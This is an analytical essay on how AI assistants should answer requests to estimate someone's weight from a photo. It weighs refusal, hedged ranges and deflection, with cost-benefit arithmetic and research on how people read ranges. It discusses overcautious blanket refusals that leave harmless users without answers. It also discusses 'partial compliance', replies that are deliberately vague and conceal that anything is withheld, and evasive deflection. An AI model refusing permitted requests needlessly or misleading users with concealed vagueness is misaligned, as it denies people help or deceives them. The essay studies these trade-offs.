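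Company rules also give some protection to other people. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone in a photo. This makes it harder to identify a stranger, but it doesn't protect a colleague whom the user already knows. In the Model Spec, OpenAI also warns about models sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that could then spread on social media. A false claim that a named celebrity weighs 120 kg could cause harm in this way.

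A worried parent or friend might send Claude a photo of someone and ask whether she has anorexia. Anthropic tells Claude that it can't diagnose mental health conditions but can suggest seeing a doctor. A weight estimate wouldn't settle the question either, since most people with eating disorders aren't underweight.

A parent can generally consent for a young child. The GDPR also allows the use of health data to protect the life or other vital interests of someone who can't consent, so it wouldn't necessarily prevent staff from estimating an unconscious patient's weight to work out a drug dose.

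## Should an assistant refuse, give a range or deflect?

None of the three policies is best for everyone who asks. Refusal protects vulnerable users without the assistant having to recognise them, but it leaves most people who ask worse off. A range is more useful and more open, though an honest one is much wider than people expect. Deflection can reveal why someone is asking, but it easily turns into evasion.

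### The case for refusing everyone

An assistant that never estimates weight can't give someone with anorexia a number to aim for, a falsely normal figure to show their family or a reason to send another photo. It doesn't have to work out who is ill, and users soon learn what to expect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives predictability as a reason for default rules and acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation.

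Refusing everyone also reveals nothing about the person in the photo. If an assistant gave figures to people of average size but refused very thin or very heavy people, those it refused could tell how it had judged their bodies. OpenAI has a similar rule for confidential instructions. If a user asks whether they contain a certain word, the model should refuse to answer even if the word isn't there, because a refusal would otherwise confirm that it is.

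The downside of refusing falls mostly on harmless users. Someone settling a bet gets no answer and may wonder what was wrong with the question. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, company policy, or that the request was wrong. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons, which blame the user. Li and colleagues warn that this can shame people when the subject is sensitive.

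That could happen here, because someone who already hates their body might hear "It wouldn't be appropriate to comment on your body" as confirmation that it is shameful. But the study is only indirect evidence. Its prompts asked for harmful material rather than opinions on a selfie, and the researchers analysed the wording of the refusals without measuring how readers felt.

Better wording would remove most of the shame. An assistant could say, "I don't estimate weight from photos, because the results are often far off, but a scale will tell you," which blames nobody. OpenAI tells its models never to be preachy when they refuse, and Anthropic tells Claude not to decline in bullet points, because the extra care helps make a refusal easier to take. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a technique that keeps a model's refusals but steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

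Even a well-worded refusal leaves people who ask for harmless reasons without an answer, and some will look for one elsewhere. Other apps may be much less careful, like the custom chatbot that called a man "subhuman". If most of the vulnerable users switched to apps like that, refusal would protect few of them and could leave some worse off. Nobody seems to have measured how many switch. Some people probably give up instead, which would be good for someone who checks compulsively.

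### How people react to different refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how 480 people in the US reacted to chatbot refusals. Participants read requests to a chatbot and were asked to imagine having a harmless or malicious motive. They then rated replies, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer, for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. The study collected 3,840 sets of ratings.

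People preferred full answers whatever their imagined motive. They disliked flat refusals most, and refusals that gave a reason somewhat less. Of the alternatives to a full answer, they liked "partial compliance" best. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

People may have liked the vague answers partly because they didn't realise that the chatbot had refused them, which weakens the study's apparent support for such answers. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". The chatbot never tells the user that it is holding anything back. If someone asks what they weigh, it might reply, "Weight depends on height, muscle and build, and everyone carries it differently." The participants were also playing a role, and none was asking about their own body.

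### Safe partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make partial answers more open by training GPT-5 to choose between three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests fully. If a request is risky but OpenAI doesn't forbid it outright, the model gives only general information. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative.

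During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. In a hypothetical example, a flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that also tells the user how to get what they need might score 1 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. A reply that seriously breaks the rules scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

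To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to prompts about illegal activity. They judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new models' unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful.

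The prompts in the wider study covered crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but not body image, and there is good reason to doubt that the results apply to it. A partial answer is safer when the harm depends on detail. For example, a general description of car theft is less useful to a thief than step-by-step instructions. A weight range is less detailed than a single number, but someone with anorexia can pick one end of it and treat that as their weight.

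Scoring a reply's safety still requires knowing who will read it. "About 65 kg" is harmless to most people but harmful to a few, so no single score suits everyone. Yuan and colleagues wanted to rely less on guessing users' intent, but the harm from a weight estimate depends more on the reader than on the wording.

The method's standard for helpfulness does carry over well. OpenAI counts a reply as helpful if it serves the user's underlying goal, even if it doesn't do exactly what they asked. An assistant can decline to estimate a user's weight and still help them choose a jacket size or check whether their scale is faulty.

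### Changing the subject

The best argument for deflection is that a question can uncover what a photo can't show. Asking "What do you need the number for?" might reveal that the user is a parent measuring out medicine, or someone who hasn't eaten for two days. The chatbots in the tests with adolescent characters never asked follow-up questions. OpenAI advises its models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and a wrong assumption about an eating disorder could do serious harm.

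Deflection can be dishonest. OpenAI counts it as lying if a model says something untrue or deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. It prefers a refusal to either kind of lie, and it doesn't allow white lies to spare someone's feelings. The model may answer as if it didn't know when asked about confidential instructions or dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon, but these exceptions don't cover a person's weight.

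Whether "I can't tell from a photo" is a lie depends on the photo and on what the user takes it to mean. The statement is close to the truth if the picture shows only a blurred face. With a clear full-length photo, the assistant still can't tell the person's exact weight, but the photo would probably improve its guess, and most people would take "I can't tell" to mean the photo doesn't help. "I can't tell exactly, and I'd rather not guess" is true in both cases.

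Evasion can also backfire. Someone who fears that they look fat may conclude from a cheerful change of subject that the truth was too bad to say. OpenAI warns, in a different context, that a lack of transparency can create a sense of a "hidden agenda". This seems especially risky with someone who already looks for hidden judgements of their appearance.

An assistant can avoid this by deflecting openly: "I'd rather not put a number on it. Has something made you worry about your weight?" But that is a refusal followed by a question. The assistant could also give an estimate and ask its question in the same reply, as OpenAI generally prefers when a request is unclear. With weight, though, the user would see the number before the assistant learned anything about them.

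Asking first makes sense only if the reply could change what the assistant does next. Even then, people can lie or may not know they are ill. Deflection is therefore more useful as a step before refusing or giving a range than as a policy in itself.

### How wide an honest range has to be

A range gives users an answer and shows them how uncertain it is. But OpenAI considers giving no answer better than giving a hedged wrong answer, so by that standard a range is better than a refusal only if it usually contains the true weight. One can calculate how wide the range must be from the mean absolute error (MAE) of the estimates.

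If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average size of an error is about 0.798 times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is therefore 1 ÷ 0.798 = 1.253 times the MAE. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so:

distance either side = 1.645 × 1.253 × MAE = 2.06 × MAE

One of the earlier estimators, from 2020, had a mean absolute error of 9.8 kg on social media photos. The table shows the range it would need to give around an estimate of 65 kg.

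| Chance that the range contains the true weight | Distance either side | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 × MAE | 57–73 kg |
| 80% | 1.61 × MAE | 49–81 kg |
| 90% | 2.06 × MAE | 45–85 kg |
| 95% | 2.46 × MAE | 41–89 kg |

The sample reply near the start, "68 to 84 kg", is less cautious than it sounds. It extends only 8 kg either side of its midpoint, so with this MAE it would miss the true weight about half the time.

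BMI ranges are also wide. The *Digital Scale* network had an average error of 7.9% on photos like those in its training data. For an estimated BMI of 27, that is 2.1 points. The 90% range is about 23 to 31, from healthy to obese. On unfamiliar photos, the error was 13.4% and the range is about 19.5 to 34.5, which covers almost everything between underweight and class 2 obesity.

Knowing the user's height narrows the weight range. If the height is accurate and the BMI error is 7.9%, the 90% range around 65 kg shrinks to 54–76 kg. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no published MAE from which to calculate a range. A company could measure its assistant's MAE by testing it on photos of a few thousand people of known weight.

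A range that is right for 90% of people overall can be wrong much more often for thin people, because estimates shrink towards the average. In the earlier example, the average BMI was 27, the standard deviation was 6 and R² was 0.6, so the 90% range is 6.2 points either side of the estimate. It would contain the true BMI of about 97% of people whose BMI is 27, but only 78% of people whose BMI is 17. The other 22% would get a range entirely above their true BMI.

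An honest range is so wide, for example 45 to 85 kg, that most adults would learn little about their weight from it. The best reason to give one is that it shows the user that a photo is a poor way to find out, so they can use a scale instead. A refusal with a short explanation could do the same, though a curious user would probably find the range more satisfying.

### What people take from a range

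No study seems to have tested whether people later remember a range or only its midpoint. Research suggests that many people don't interpret ranges as intended.

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that people differ widely in how likely they think the different values in a range are. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people saw a range and had to say which values were most likely. They split fairly evenly between saying that all the values were equally likely and saying that the middle ones were more likely. A few chose the values at the ends. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level helped people read the range correctly.

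Being good with numbers may not prevent the mistake. In that research, numerate people were more likely to favour the middle of the range, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found them more prone to treat all the values as about equally likely.

Some people who are given a range assume the highest figure is correct. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study in which Johnson and Slovic told people that a chemical in drinking water most likely posed a cancer risk of 1 in a million, but that the risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half of the participants thought the highest figure was correct. Assuming the worst about a cancer risk may feel prudent, and a person who is afraid of being heavy may likewise assume the highest weight in a range.

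Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in *Seeing What You Want to See* that people's motives also affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought were likely. Someone who hopes their diet is working could read "45 to 85 kg" as good news, while someone else could read it as proof that they weigh 85 kg.

Naming a most likely weight may help people read the range, but it also gives them a single number to focus on. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre found in *What is a “likely” amount?* that people call the most typical value “likely” even when its probability is small. When the mean absolute error is 9.8 kg, someone estimated at 65 kg has only about a 3% chance of weighing 65 kg to the nearest kilogram.

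The wording around the number also matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Most of the experiments used unemployment or migration figures.

Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure didn't noticeably make people think it was more uncertain. Adding a range did, and stating outright that the figure could be higher or lower had about twice as much effect. But halving or doubling the width of the range didn't significantly change how certain people thought the figure was. Width may matter more with body weight, because most people understand how large a 40 kg gap is, while few know what a normal margin of error for unemployment is.

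Given these findings, "about 65 kg" is a poor hedge, although OpenAI recommends words like "about" and "around" for uncertain numbers and treats ranges as optional. "Anywhere from 45 to 85 kg, so I wouldn't rely on this" should work better. In the experiments, an explicit warning also lowered people's trust in the number, which is a drawback for a statistics office but desirable for a photo estimate.

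Users can interpret a stated confidence level in different ways. In interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some chatbot users took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was correct, others thought it showed how much sources agreed, and some thought the AI had already checked its answer. An assistant that adds "I'm 90% confident" to its range could make the range sound better tested than it is.

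### When a number does more good than harm

Whether to answer at all depends on how many of the people asking are vulnerable, and on how the harm to them compares with the benefit to everyone else. If an answer gives each harmless user a benefit *b* and does each vulnerable user a harm *h*, and a share *p* of the people asking are vulnerable, then answering does more good than harm when:

(1 − p) × b > p × h

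which means that:

p < b ÷ (b + h)

Suppose, for illustration, that an estimate harms a vulnerable user 20 times as much as it benefits a user who isn't vulnerable. Refusing everyone is then better if more than 1 in 21 of the people asking, or about 4.8%, are vulnerable. If the share is 5%, just above that threshold, the assistant should refuse everyone.

It can do much better if it can recognise some of the vulnerable users. Say that it notices warning signs in 70% of vulnerable users and wrongly sees them in 5% of the others. Out of 2,000 people:

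| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Share who are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 95 | 42% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 1,805 | 1.6% |

The unflagged group is now well below the threshold and the flagged group is far above it. If each harmless user's benefit counts as 1 and each vulnerable user's harm as 20, answering everyone has a total value of 1,900 − 2,000 = −100, refusing everyone has a value of 0, and answering only unflagged users has a value of 1,805 − 600 = 1,205.

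Nobody knows the true values of these numbers. The earlier figures for eating disorders are only a rough guide, because people who ask an AI to judge their bodies may be more vulnerable than average. With the same detector and the same ratio of harm to benefit, answering unflagged users stops being worthwhile once about 14% of the people asking are vulnerable. If 5% are vulnerable, answering stops being worthwhile when the harm is more than about 60 times the benefit. A real detector may also be worse than this one, since models in the eating disorder tests often missed clear clues.

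Under this rule, a hedged range is better than an accurate number only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit, since a range is less useful. If a range halves the benefit and cuts the harm from 20 to 5, the threshold rises to 9.1%, but if it cuts the harm only to 15, the threshold falls to 3.2% and the assistant should answer fewer people than it would with a single number. Research on how people read ranges can't establish which reduction in harm is more realistic.

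The same calculation can test the argument that refused users will go to worse apps. If half of the vulnerable users would get an equally harmful number elsewhere, refusing them prevents only half the harm, and the threshold rises to 9.1%. But if half of the other users would also get their answer elsewhere, refusing them loses only half the benefit, and the threshold returns to 4.8%. The argument therefore works only if vulnerable users are more likely than others to switch apps, or if the other apps do them more harm than the assistant would.

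Many people will object to adding up harms and benefits this way. In the example, 30 vulnerable users still get a number, and it seems wrong to risk someone's relapse to satisfy many other people's curiosity. Taken strictly, that objection would also rule out bathroom scales, which can harm the same people. But scales are far more useful than photo estimates, so the objection to photo estimates is much stronger.

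### Four requests under each policy

The best policy changes with the request.

| Request | Refusal | Hedged range | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious adult asks what they weigh | Safe, but they learn nothing and may feel judged | Answers the question, though a scale would do it better | Seems odd or patronising |
| An adult says they have barely eaten for days, then asks what they weigh | Gives them no target, but is cold unless it also offers support | Gives them a number to get below, which may also look falsely normal | Can lead to support, if the assistant admits that it won't estimate |
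| A parent wants a child's weight to work out a medicine dose | Safe if it tells them how to get the weight, but otherwise they may guess | Too wide for a dose, and they may use the midpoint | Asking for the child's age and measured weight is the right first step |
| Someone asks what a colleague in a photo weighs | Protects a person who never agreed to this | May embarrass the colleague, even if it is wrong | May reveal a worried friend, but a bully can lie |

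With the curious adult, the assistant mostly has to choose between giving a range and politely refusing, and the choice doesn't matter much. A range seems better because the question is reasonable and the assistant can answer it truthfully. The assistant shouldn't say whether the weight is good or bad, since the person didn't ask.

The assistant shouldn't give a number to the person who has barely eaten, even if they insist it would reassure them. It is better to say plainly that it won't estimate their weight, and then express concern about how little they are eating, than to deflect with a clever change of subject.

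In the parent's case, the range shows why an estimate is dangerous. The South Korean photo app for children had an average error of 12.4%. If it estimated a child's weight at 15 kg, the 90% range would be about 11 to 19 kg, and the dose at the top would be about 1.7 times the dose at the bottom. If Claude can't find the medicine's label, Anthropic tells it to send the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. A parent with a scale can also weigh themselves with and without the child in their arms and subtract.

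When a user uploads a photo of a colleague, the colleague gains nothing from an estimate and could be hurt by one. Refusing makes sense when the user says the photo shows someone else, even though a user can get around the refusal by claiming to be the person in it. The assistant should withhold only the number, so that a blind user can still get a description of a friend.

### Mixing the policies

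An assistant could give most adults a range, refuse when there are warning signs and ask about the user's purpose when it matters. Age is the simplest criterion for deciding whom to refuse. Eating disorders often start in adolescence, so a larger share of the teenagers who ask are probably vulnerable, and they benefit no more than adults from an estimate. Both are reasons to refuse teenagers. If the assistant mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult misses out only on a rough guess.

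An assistant can still respect teenagers when it refuses their requests. OpenAI wants its models to be "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults" and to set clear expectations. Saying "I don't guess weights from photos for anyone under 18" meets these aims better than a vague remark that every body is beautiful.

Context is harder to judge. In the illustrative example, 58% of the flagged users weren't vulnerable, so a refusal shouldn't imply that the person has an eating disorder. "I'd rather not put a number on your body from a photo" is suitable whether or not they are ill. Anthropic also tells Claude to watch for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. A fifth photo in the same evening, from a slightly different angle, looks much more like body checking than the first did. Claude should then raise its concern kindly, without going back over its earlier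 replies.

A determined user can get round this by starting a new chat and not mentioning that they aren't eating. A policy based on context therefore works best for people who mention their difficulties. Refusing everyone would prevent this workaround, but users could still ask a different assistant.

The assistant can also consider the type of product, which is a clue to who the users are and why they are asking. An app for people recovering from eating disorders should refuse every time, since most of its users are vulnerable. Online pharmacies and apps for blind people rarely need to show the user a number. OpenAI lets developers change many of its models' defaults, so a fitness app could give more estimates than ChatGPT does. It would need a good reason, because people preoccupied with their weight may be especially likely to use it.

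Answering some users and refusing others is less predictable than refusing everyone. Two friends could send similar photos and get different replies, and the one who was refused might worry that their body was the reason. That worry would be mostly unfounded if the decision depended on users' age and what they write, and never on how thin or heavy they look. The company would also have to publish this rule so that the friend could find out that their weight or shape wasn't the reason.
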